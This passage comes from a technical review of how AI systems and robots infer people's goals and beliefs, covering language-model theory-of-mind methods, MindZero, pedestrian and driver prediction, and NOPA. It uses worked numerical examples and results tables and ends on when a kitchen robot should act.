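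NIPE saves the modeller time, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for planning because it still searches for a route to every goal. The translation can also contain unnoticed errors. Ying and colleagues rejected code that was invalid or would not run, but a kitchen model that wrongly lets the cook pour batter into a full tin would still run.

*AutoToM* automates another of the modeller's decisions, which mental variables to include. In one of its examples, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model contains only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes, and it gives a probability of 50%. *AutoToM* then scores this model:

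utility = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

The uncertainty is the entropy of the answer, which is 0.693 for a 50–50 split between two options. The variables add a penalty of 0.04, so the utility is −0.733, just below the required −0.693. *AutoToM* therefore adds Kavya's goal and her action. This is informative because she would be unlikely to make an anniversary bouquet from roses she thought were damaged. If extra variables don't help enough, *AutoToM* includes one earlier step of the story and tries again.

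The score measures how certain an answer is, not whether it is right. With a penalty of 0.04, a two-way question passes the threshold at about 64% confidence, even if the answer is wrong. The selected models still performed well in practice. With GPT-4o as its language model, *AutoToM* averaged 80.9% on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% for a version with hand-specified variables.

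### Asking a language model for the likelihoods

*AutoToM* uses a language model instead of a planner. The model estimates how probable each action, observation or belief is, given the other variables. This removes the search, but the answers depend on how well the language model predicts what people would do.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, tried to improve these estimates. They kept the structure of a POMDP and had a language model supply the probability of each action given a goal and a belief. Very large language models know more about the world but are expensive to train further. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained a small one on simulated household tasks and used the change in its answers to correct a large one:

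P(a) ∝ P_large(a) × P_trained(a) / P_untrained(a)

Suppose the large model gives a probability of 20% that someone will open the fridge next and 80% that they will open the cupboard. If training raised the small model's probability for the fridge from 30% to 60%, the correction doubles the fridge's weight and reduces the cupboard's by the factor 40/70. The fridge then has a probability of 47%. (These numbers are invented.)

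The method correctly answered 81.3% of the 600 questions in MMToM-QA, which involve simulated people looking for things at home. Half the questions are about beliefs and half are about goals. The best earlier method scored 4.6 percentage points lower, and people scored 93.0%. Increasing the size of an untrained model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised its accuracy only from 65.2% to 69.4%. Each question offers two possible answers, so a high score shows that the likelihoods usually rank two given explanations correctly, which is much easier than finding one goal among thousands.

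Language models have also supplied likelihoods for a robot working with people. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm build a structure out of nine coloured pieces. Each has only a view of the finished structure from their own side. For each of four views the person might have been given, a language model lists the moves the person would plausibly make and compares them with the moves the person has made. The result serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A conventional program checks that the robot's moves are physically possible.

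Five participants needed 5.2 steps on average with this robot and 6.4 with a version that didn't infer their goal. The difference is encouraging, but five people are too few to rule out chance. The robot revised its goal probabilities only every second turn, or about twice per task. The study therefore doesn't show that the method could keep up with a cook who acts every 0.6 seconds.

### Hypotheses in plain language

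*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model both to generate hypotheses and to estimate likelihoods. Its method, thought-tracing, resembles Sequential Inverse Plan Search, but its particles are sentences about what someone thinks instead of formal goals and plans. The language model writes four such sentences and revises them after each step. It then rates how likely the person's action would be under each one, on a six-option scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". Finally, the method resamples the hypotheses and rewords any near-duplicates.

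The method is more flexible because nobody has to list the possible thoughts in advance. On 200 questions from MMToM-QA, it raised the accuracy of all four language models tested on questions about beliefs, but lowered their accuracy on questions about goals.

| Language model | Goal questions, alone | Goal questions, with thought-tracing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9% | 27.6% |
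| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.7% | 29.6% |

The language models scored below the 50% that guessing would give, so they were repeatedly making the same kind of mistake. Kim and colleagues read through the errors and found one such mistake. When someone searching the house kept coming across an object and leaving it there, the models tended to suggest that the person was looking for that object.

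Inverse planning leads to the opposite conclusion. If someone who wants an apple would leave one behind only one time in ten, while someone who wants something else would almost always leave it, then each apple the person passes makes an apple about ten times less likely to be the goal. The language models seem to have treated an object that came up often as important, without accounting for what someone who wanted it would have done. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explicit Bayesian models remain more reliable in closed settings, where the possible goals and actions are known.

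### Predicting actions without inferring goals

Some behaviour is so routine that an observer may be able to predict it without inferring a goal. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions, such as a program for patrolling the room anticlockwise. The method then weights the programs using Bayes' rule, with a higher prior for shorter ones. Each program assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and ε set to 0.1 for illustration, a correct prediction raises a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted a different action.

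Unlike inverse planning with a policy that depends only on the present state and the goal, a program can keep track of where it is in a routine. It also takes very little time to run, so predicting ten steps ahead takes hardly longer than predicting one. The other methods based on language models had to generate new text for every step.

Jha and colleagues asked 10 people to act out 10 routines in a grid world, and 25 others to predict what those people would do next. Overall, the inferred programs were about as accurate as the human predictors. The programs did better on repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, but much worse on tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Programs inferred in one layout could also predict actions in another, though less accurately.

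A kitchen robot could use such programs to predict that someone will make coffee at seven, as they do every morning. The programs would be less useful when the coffee has run out, because the robot would then have to infer whether the person wanted coffee in particular or just something hot.

### Training a network to give the answer

The remaining option is to skip the likelihoods too and train a network to turn actions directly into goals or predictions. An early example is *Machine theory of mind* (2018), by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), by Doering, Malladi and colleagues, describes that network as learning from the behaviour of many agents and then making predictions about new ones, without a hand-built model of how they planned. But no part of the network was tied to a particular belief or desire, so it was hard to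 tell why it made a given prediction.

Researchers call this approach amortised inference. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later inference requires little. A precomputed table of action values works on the same principle, but it needs an entry for every state. A network can produce an answer for a state that was not in its training data, although the answer is not guaranteed to be right.

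Doering and colleagues built a network with separate outputs for preferences, beliefs and goals. They simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 destinations. Each pedestrian had stable preferences and could wrongly believe that up to five destinations were closed. The network trained on 2,040 walks labelled with the true preferences, beliefs and goals. Doering and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian model that already had a good description of how the pedestrians chose their routes.

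| Share of the walk seen | Network, familiar walkers | Bayesian model, familiar walkers | Network, new walkers | Bayesian model, new walkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 50% | 34% | 34% | 38% | 40% |
| 75% | 48% | 48% | 52% | 58% |
| 100% | 52% | 94% | 56% | 94% |

*How often each method ranked the true destination first, when the walkers had combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training.*

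A quarter of the way through a walk, when a prediction would be most useful, the Bayesian model was clearly better than the network, especially with new walkers. Halfway through, the two were about equally good. The large gap at the end is less important because the walker has already arrived. The network receives no signal that the walk is over, and it averages the final position with all the earlier ones.

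The Bayesian model had an unusual advantage because it included a precise description of how the walkers moved, which no one would have for real people. With only 24 destinations, it also needs little more than a table of distances, so the network could save almost no planning computation. The experiment therefore tests the network's accuracy but not its ability to save computation, which is the main reason for using one.

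The separate outputs let researchers change one belief and see how the prediction changes. In the simulation, nobody walks to a place they think is closed, so marking the walker's destination as closed should have reduced its probability to zero. It fell by only about two percentage points on average. Changing the preferences had a much larger effect, which suggests that the network's predictions relied mostly on what walkers liked and made little use of their beliefs. In the kitchen, it might still predict that the cook will look for flour in a cupboard the cook thinks is empty.

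### How MindZero learns without labels

Doering and colleagues could label every walk because they had written the simulation. Nobody can record the true goals and beliefs of real cooks at every step. Zhang and colleagues designed *MindZero* to learn from behaviour alone. During training, it repeats the following steps:

1. A small language model receives a description of the scene and of the person's actions so far. It writes several possible goals and gives each a probability.
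2. A separate scorer estimates how likely the actions would be under each goal, and how plausible the goal is in itself. In a simple grid world, the scorer is a planner. In the household tests, it is a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B.
3. The scores determine a reward, and reinforcement learning makes answers with a high reward more likely in future.

After training, the scorer is no longer needed. The small model produces its goals and probabilities in a single run, without calling a planner.

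The reward for a set of goals with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on is:

R = Σ qᵢ log[ P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first sum is high if the probable goals explain the actions well. The second term is the entropy of the answer, which is higher when the probability is spread over several goals. Their total is highest for the answer that Bayes' rule would give. Suppose the model proposes pancakes and muffins, and the likelihood times the prior is 0.03 for pancakes and 0.01 for muffins. Bayes' rule gives pancakes a probability of 75%.

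| Probability given to pancakes | Reward | Reward without the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.36 | −4.06 |
| 75% | −3.22 | −3.78 |
| 100% | −3.51 | −3.51 |

With the full formula, 75% scores highest. Without the entropy term, the model scores highest by putting all the probability on pancakes, even if their lead is small.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the method and measuring how much faster a simulated person finished household tasks with the helper. The full method gave a speedup of 19.1%, which fell to 5.2% without the entropy term. A version that proposed only one goal at a time reached 10.3%, because it settled on a goal too early. Removing the check on whether a goal was plausible reduced the speedup only to 17.0%. The check rules out goals such as wanting every object in the house, which would make almost any action look sensible.

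The planning is still done, but during training, before the system observes anyone in the kitchen. The household version trained on 968 moments from 20 simulated episodes. With 32 sampled answers for each moment and 20 passes through the data, the scorer assessed about 620,000 answers, each listing up to ten goals.

### How much did it help?

In the household tests, a helper watched a simulated person set the table, load the fridge or dishwasher, or prepare food. The speedup is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with the helper, minus one, so a speedup of 19.1% means the task took about 16% less time. All the helpers used the same planner to choose their actions and differed only in how they inferred the person's goal.

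| Source of the goal probabilities | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goals | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| *MindZero*, trained from Qwen3-4B | 19.1% |

The trained model did better than Qwen3-235B, which had scored its answers during training. Judging whether a proposed goal fits someone's actions may be easier than coming up with a good goal, so a model can learn from a scorer that would make a worse helper. Training did not work for Llama-3.2-3B. It could not produce goals in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first had it imitate a larger model. It seems to have picked up that model's poor guesses along with the format, and reached only 4.3%.

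The lead over Gemini-3-Flash is small and comes from 16 test episodes, each run three times. The general models also had to answer without extended reasoning so that they could respond fast enough for the task. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models with stronger ones, so the table doesn't show whether a small trained model would outperform the new ones.

In the grid world, *MindZero* gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave none. These two general models' goal predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up. But the comparison favours *MindZero*, because only its instructions included the fact that the person always went to the nearer object first.

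Zhang and colleagues left *AutoToM* and thought-tracing out of the helper tests because they were too slow, but did compare them on the MMToM-QA questions.

| Method | Accuracy with Qwen3-4B | Computation per question with Qwen3-4B | Accuracy with Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 42.8% | 10.9 | 67.2% |
| Thought-tracing | 54.5% | 291.2 | 72.3% |
| *AutoToM* | 54.7% | 177.5 | 80.2% |
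| *MindZero* | 72.7% | 13.1 | not trained |

*Computation in trillions of floating-point operations.*

When both used the same small language model, *MindZero* was much more accurate than *AutoToM* and needed less than a tenth of the computation. However, unlike the other methods, *MindZero* was trained on examples from the same benchmark. *AutoToM* with Gemini-3-Flash was more accurate than the best version of *MindZero*, which reached 77.8%. Explicit inference with a strong language model is therefore still a good choice when there is time to wait for the answer.

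### The test with people

Zhang and colleagues also had 12 students carry out four household tasks in a simulated apartment, using a computer interface.

| Task | Alone | With Qwen3-4B, untrained | With *MindZero* | With Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| 2 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| 3 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| 4 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speedup | | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

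*Average number of steps to complete each task.*

*MindZero* helped people on all four tasks, whereas the same model before training slowed them down on two. The speedup was close to the 19.1% measured with simulated people, which suggests that the training carried over to real people.

The difference between *MindZero* and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The reported standard errors are about six percentage points, which matches the variation between the four task averages. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

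### Unfamiliar goals, places and people

*MindZero* covers far more goals than a planner could prepare for. Its household version builds each goal from 5 types of task, 11 kinds of object and 5 destinations. Even with at most three of each object, there are about 4.2 million combinations for each destination, compared with 4,095 goals in the twelve-object kitchen. But the vocabulary is fixed, and the instructions also specify that the person does only one task and takes everything to the same place.

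It is less clear how well the model works in a new home. Zhang and colleagues trained it in apartments 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 and tested it in apartments 3 and 6, so only apartment 6 was new. If someone moves the fridge, a planner needs only a corrected map to calculate the new routes. A trained model gets the new layout in its description of the scene, but the accuracy of its inferences depends on how similar the layout is to those it trained on.

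Trained networks can also struggle with new people. For comparison, Mangalindan and colleagues trained two robot policies by having them build structures together. In simulation, the pair finished every task, in five steps on average. When one of the policies worked with a language model instead, they failed all ten tasks. Four out of five human partners gave up in frustration. These policies chose moves without explicitly inferring goals, but a network that learns goal inference from one kind of simulated person could fail in the same way.

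A helper also needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that goals given a probability of 90% turn out to be right nine times out of ten. *MindZero*'s reward encourages calibration only relative to the scorer. If the scorer also tends to infer that people want whatever they keep walking past, training will teach the small model to make the same mistake with confidence. The speedups show that the probabilities were useful in these tasks, but don't measure calibration directly. Mangalindan and colleagues name calibrated uncertainty as future work for their robot.

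One possible safeguard is to have a trained model suggest goals and a planner check them. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* suggests that people guess goals in a similar way. With ten particles per goal and an average search of 38 states per particle, the planner would examine 3,800 states for ten suggested goals, compared with 1.6 million for all 4,095 goals. With software a thousand times faster than the 2020 version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the first round of plans would take about 0.13 seconds instead of 50. The planner could reject a suggested goal that didn't fit the cook's actions, but it couldn't add one that the trained model had missed.

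## Where do MDP-based predictors already run in real time?

Walking is much easier to predict in real time than cooking, because the only state a robot needs is often the person's position on the floor. The robot can then solve the planning problems before anyone moves. Roboticists have used MDPs this way since the late 2000s. In driving and housework, real-time systems usually keep Bayes' rule but reduce or replace the planning.

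### Predicting where someone will walk

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, used an MDP to predict people's paths so that a robot could reach its destination without getting in their way. The model learns from past paths how costly people find different features of the environment. Because these costs are tied to features rather than locations, the model can still predict paths after the layout changes.

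Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, had applied the same idea to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers. Their model uses a softmax over whole routes:

P(route) ∝ exp(−cost of the route)

An observer can use this to infer a destination from part of a route. Let Z(s, g) be the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes from position s to destination g. If the person started at s₀ and is now at s, then:

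P(g | route so far) ∝ P(g) × Z(s, g) / Z(s₀, g)

The total reward along the route so far is the same for every destination, so it cancels out. In the corridor example, counting only the direct routes, two steps right multiply the weight of goal B by e² and that of goal A by e⁻². This gives B a probability of 0.98, the same as before.

If the robot has stored the values of Z, each update takes two lookups and a division per destination, no matter how long the person has been walking. Fox (2015) labels the goal update O(1), meaning constant time, in the lecture slides *Inverse Optimal Control*.

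The robot must still be given the possible destinations in advance, as *Pedestrian Prediction by Planning using Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out. Pedestrians also react to one another, which makes the planning problem much larger. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) handles this with an approximation that is a little less accurate. The resulting model still predicted people's paths at a busy campus intersection better than a model that treated each person separately.

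### Noticing when the model is wrong

Someone may walk to a place that isn't on the robot's list, or step around a spill that the robot can't see. To handle such cases, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, infer β while the person walks and treat it as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person's movement.

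Their robot is a small quadcopter crossing a room. The state is the person's position, and the action value is minus the length of the next step and the straight-line distance from there to the goal. This formula makes value iteration unnecessary. The robot repeats the following steps:

1. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β.
2. When the person moves, it calculates how likely that movement was under each value and applies Bayes' rule.
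3. It shifts the probabilities slightly towards equality, so that older movements count for less.
4. It predicts where the person could be at each future moment, averaging over the values of β.
5. It plans a path that keeps the estimated probability of a collision below 1%.

Suppose for simplicity that β is either 0.1 or 2, with equal probability, and that the person is in the corridor with one known goal. The probability of a step towards the goal is 55% if β is 0.1 and 98% if β is 2. After three steps towards the goal, the probability that β is 2 rises to 85%, and the probability of another step towards the goal is 92%. If the person then steps back, these probabilities fall to 19% and 63%. (This leaves out step 3.) The predicted positions spread out, so the robot keeps a greater distance.

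With several possible destinations, the robot tracks every combination of destination and β. Two destinations and ten values of β make only 20 combinations.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared their method, which inferred β, with versions that fixed β at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the robot that inferred β usually stayed further from them and reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the robot's list, the robot that inferred β was several seconds faster than the other two and came about as close to people as they did.

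The paper also demonstrates the system on a real quadcopter, but doesn't report the time per update or how often the robot identified the right goal. A low β doesn't indicate where the person is going, but a robot that only has to keep out of the way doesn't need that information.

### Predicting other drivers

Roads limit where a car can go, which keeps the list of possible goals short. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) introduced IGP2, a system that infers which road another car will take. The state includes each car's position, direction, speed and acceleration. The goals are mainly the connecting roads and the visible end of the current road.

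For each goal, IGP2 searches for two plans. One is the best plan from the car's first observed position, with reward r̂. The other begins with what the car has actually done and then continues as well as possible, with reward r̄. The likelihood is:

L = exp(β(r̄ − r̂))

A car that moves to the outside lane of a roundabout and slows down is wasting time unless it is taking the next exit, so a predictor can infer that it is probably leaving. The predictor's search stays short because each action it considers is a whole sequence of manoeuvres, such as following the lane to an exit, giving way and turning.

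| Situation | IGP2 | Most probable goal only | Others keep their lane and speed | Always waits for priority traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 5.97 | 5.99 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Entering a junction | 7.24 | 7.23 | 9.80 | 12.89 |
| Entering a roundabout | 8.54 | 8.36 | 10.49 | 10.90 |
| Merging into a queue | 10.83 | 10.40 | 12.83 | 16.78 |

*Average driving time in seconds over 100 simulated runs of each situation.*

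Inferring goals let the car enter gaps earlier in three of the four situations. However, the other cars were simulated, and their manoeuvres came from the same set that IGP2 uses to infer goals, so they were probably easier to predict than real drivers.

*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) tested IGP2's goal inference on recorded traffic at three German junctions and a roundabout. IGP2's method was the only one tested that was too slow for real time. In 1% to 10% of samples, depending on the site, it also found no plan to the driver's true goal and gave that goal a probability of zero.

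GRIT replaces the two searches with decision trees trained on recorded traffic. Each tree applies up to seven simple tests, such as whether the car is in the correct lane for the goal. It starts with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a learned weight after each test. For the goal of going straight on at one junction, being in the correct lane multiplies the likelihood by 1.97, and pointing left multiplies it by 0.30. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with how often drivers choose each goal.

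This takes 4.9 milliseconds on average, according to *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022). GRIT was more accurate than IGP2. It matched a recurrent neural network at two of the four sites and was slightly less accurate at the other two. Its trees are also simple enough for a computer to check. Brewitt and colleagues proved that at one junction, GRIT always gives a car in the lane for going straight on a probability above 20% of doing so.

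GRIT infers goals without planning, so its speed doesn't show that planning is fast. It also needs training data from each site. Its successor OGRIT, which the 2022 paper introduces, trains one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, so the same trees work at different sites. OGRIT also accounts for vehicles hidden behind buildings, and takes 26 milliseconds.

The field still uses planning. *Flash* (2022) combines Bayesian inverse planning with neural networks that predict a car's motion. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes inverse-planning methods that learn different cost functions for different driving styles.

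### Working on a task together

The cooking agents in *Too many cooks* infer one another's subtasks. They outperformed agents using alternative methods and could also work with unfamiliar types of partner. In a separate experiment, the model's inferences resembled those of human observers. These results support inverse planning as a way to coordinate, but they come from small cooking games.

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses a larger set of goals. In its Online Watch-And-Help challenge, a helper is in a simulated apartment with someone who is setting a table, filling a dishwasher or fridge, preparing a meal or getting snacks. The helper doesn't know which of 661 possible goals the person has.

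NOPA uses a neural network to suggest goals and a planner to check them:

1. The network compares the apartment's initial and current states and proposes 20 goals, some of which may be the same.
2. For each proposal, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps.
3. After each action, the helper discards every proposal whose plan doesn't include that action.
4. When no proposals remain, or the 15 steps are over, the network suggests 20 more.

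In one example, the person was setting a table for three. They walked towards the dishwasher, so by step 2 the helper had rejected goals that involved food elsewhere in the kitchen. At step 8 the person took a fork, and the helper went to get a plate, which was useful even though the helper wasn't sure which table the person was setting until step 10.

Puig and colleagues tested NOPA in two apartments that were not in its training data. Among the helpers that had to infer the goal, NOPA gave the largest speedup and was the most accurate early in the task. Removing either the planner or the trained network made it worse. A helper that knew the goal from the start reached a speedup of 129%, or 56% fewer steps.

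Ten people also controlled the main character. NOPA's speedup with them did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person (p = 0.40), but the comparison covered only ten test episodes. The paper reports speed in simulated steps and doesn't give computing time per step, so we can't tell from it whether the helper could keep up with someone in a real kitchen.

More recent work relaxes some assumptions about goals. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) deals with people who change goals while working with a robot, and *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses language as well as actions.

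### What makes these systems fast?

| System | State | Goals considered | Calculation while the person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter | Position on the floor | A few destinations | One formula for each goal, movement and β |
| IGP2 | Position, direction, speed and acceleration of each car | Nearby roads | Two searches per goal |
| GRIT | Nine features per goal | Nearby roads | One decision tree per goal |
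| NOPA | Locations of people and objects | 20 proposals from 661 goals | Plans of up to 15 steps |

The quadcopter and the cars have few goals to consider, and NOPA keeps its list short by sampling. IGP2 limits its planning by combining manoeuvres, and NOPA does so by looking only 15 steps ahead. GRIT does its heavy computation during training.

A planner can also compute the robot's response in advance. *Intention-Aware Motion Planning* solves a planning problem that covers each of a pedestrian's possible intentions. During the encounter, the robot only has to infer the intention and follow the stored plan.

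These shortcuts are harder to use when a cook may have false beliefs. NOPA assumes that both the person and the helper can see the whole state, and Puig and colleagues leave partial observability to future work. The quadcopter's formula would also fail in a room with walls, because a wall might block the straight line to a goal. The robot would then need stored values or a search.

### When is a prediction early enough?

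Identifying a person's goal helps an assistant only before the person reaches it. Doering and colleagues' Bayesian model was usually wrong about the goal after the first quarter of a walk, though it was nearly always right at the end.

Brewitt and colleagues measured accuracy at 11 evenly spaced points along each car's path. Puig and colleagues tracked an F1 score throughout each task. This score is high only if the helper predicts most parts of the goal and few that don't belong to it.

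Even early accuracy can be misleading. If most drivers take the same exit, a predictor that always guesses that exit will usually be right before a car has done anything informative. Brewitt and colleagues included this kind of guess as a baseline. They also discarded paths that reached none of the listed goals, so their results don't show how GRIT would handle a driver who stops to park.

The share of the action observed also doesn't measure how much time is left. When a person is halfway through a ten-second walk to the cupboard, a robot has five seconds to act, so even a perfect prediction comes too late if the robot needs eight seconds to fetch something.

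### When should a robot help?

Suppose a cook is making either muffins or pancakes. The frying pan is already on the stove, so the robot can help only by fetching the muffin tin. If it goes now, it saves the cook 20 seconds if the dish is muffins, but costs them 30 seconds by getting in the way if it is pancakes. With a probability p of muffins, the expected saving is:

20p − 30(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above 60%. The robot could also wait for the cook's next action. Suppose that action will reveal the dish, but fetching the tin afterwards will save only 12 seconds. Waiting then saves 12p seconds on average, because the robot does nothing if the dish is pancakes.

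| Probability of muffins | Fetch the tin now | Wait for the next action |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 6 |
| 70% | 5 | 8.4 |
| 80% | 10 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 15 | 10.8 |

*Expected seconds saved.*

The robot should wait until the probability reaches about 79%, even though helping has a positive expected value from 60%. If the next action will be the same for both dishes, such as cracking an egg, waiting only loses time, so at 70% the robot should fetch the tin at once.

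The threshold also depends on how much time a wrong guess wastes. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers the goal and helps with the movement. The person can override the robot at any time. If overriding cut the time lost to a wrong guess from 30 seconds to 5, helping immediately would save time on average whenever the guess had above a 20% chance of being right, instead of 60%.

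All of this depends on accurate probabilities. If the robot estimates an 80% chance of muffins but the true figure is 55%, fetching the tin loses 2.5 seconds on average instead of saving 10.

Acting only on the most probable goal can be dangerous in traffic. The version of IGP2 that did this was 0.2 seconds faster at the roundabout and 0.4 seconds faster in the queue. But when Albrecht and colleagues made the other car suddenly accelerate and drive straight on, this version collided in 2% to 3% of runs, while the full version, which also considered less likely goals, had no collisions.

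A robot can often help without settling on one goal. If both dishes need a mixing bowl, and fetching it saves 9 seconds, then at 70% this is better than either fetching the tin or waiting. NOPA looks for such opportunities by scoring each possible subgoal:

value = p × max(L_person − L_robot, 0) − L_robot − 5 × added disorder

Here p is the share of the current proposals that include the subgoal. L_person and L_robot are the numbers of steps the person and the robot would need to reach it. If the robot doesn't know which table the plates are for, it can hand them to the person, who will probably need to hold them in either case. The last term discourages the robot from moving things unnecessarily and rewards it for putting back objects that nobody needs. Without it, the robot caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

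The formula leaves out the value of what the robot could learn by waiting. Ghose and colleagues include the value of information in the robot's planning. Their robot simulates several steps of its own and the person's possible actions, then chooses an action that balances learning the goal against making progress on the task. It does this to steer the person towards a state where different goals call for different actions. In the muffin example, the robot could fetch the eggs itself, so that the cook next reaches for either the tin or the pan.
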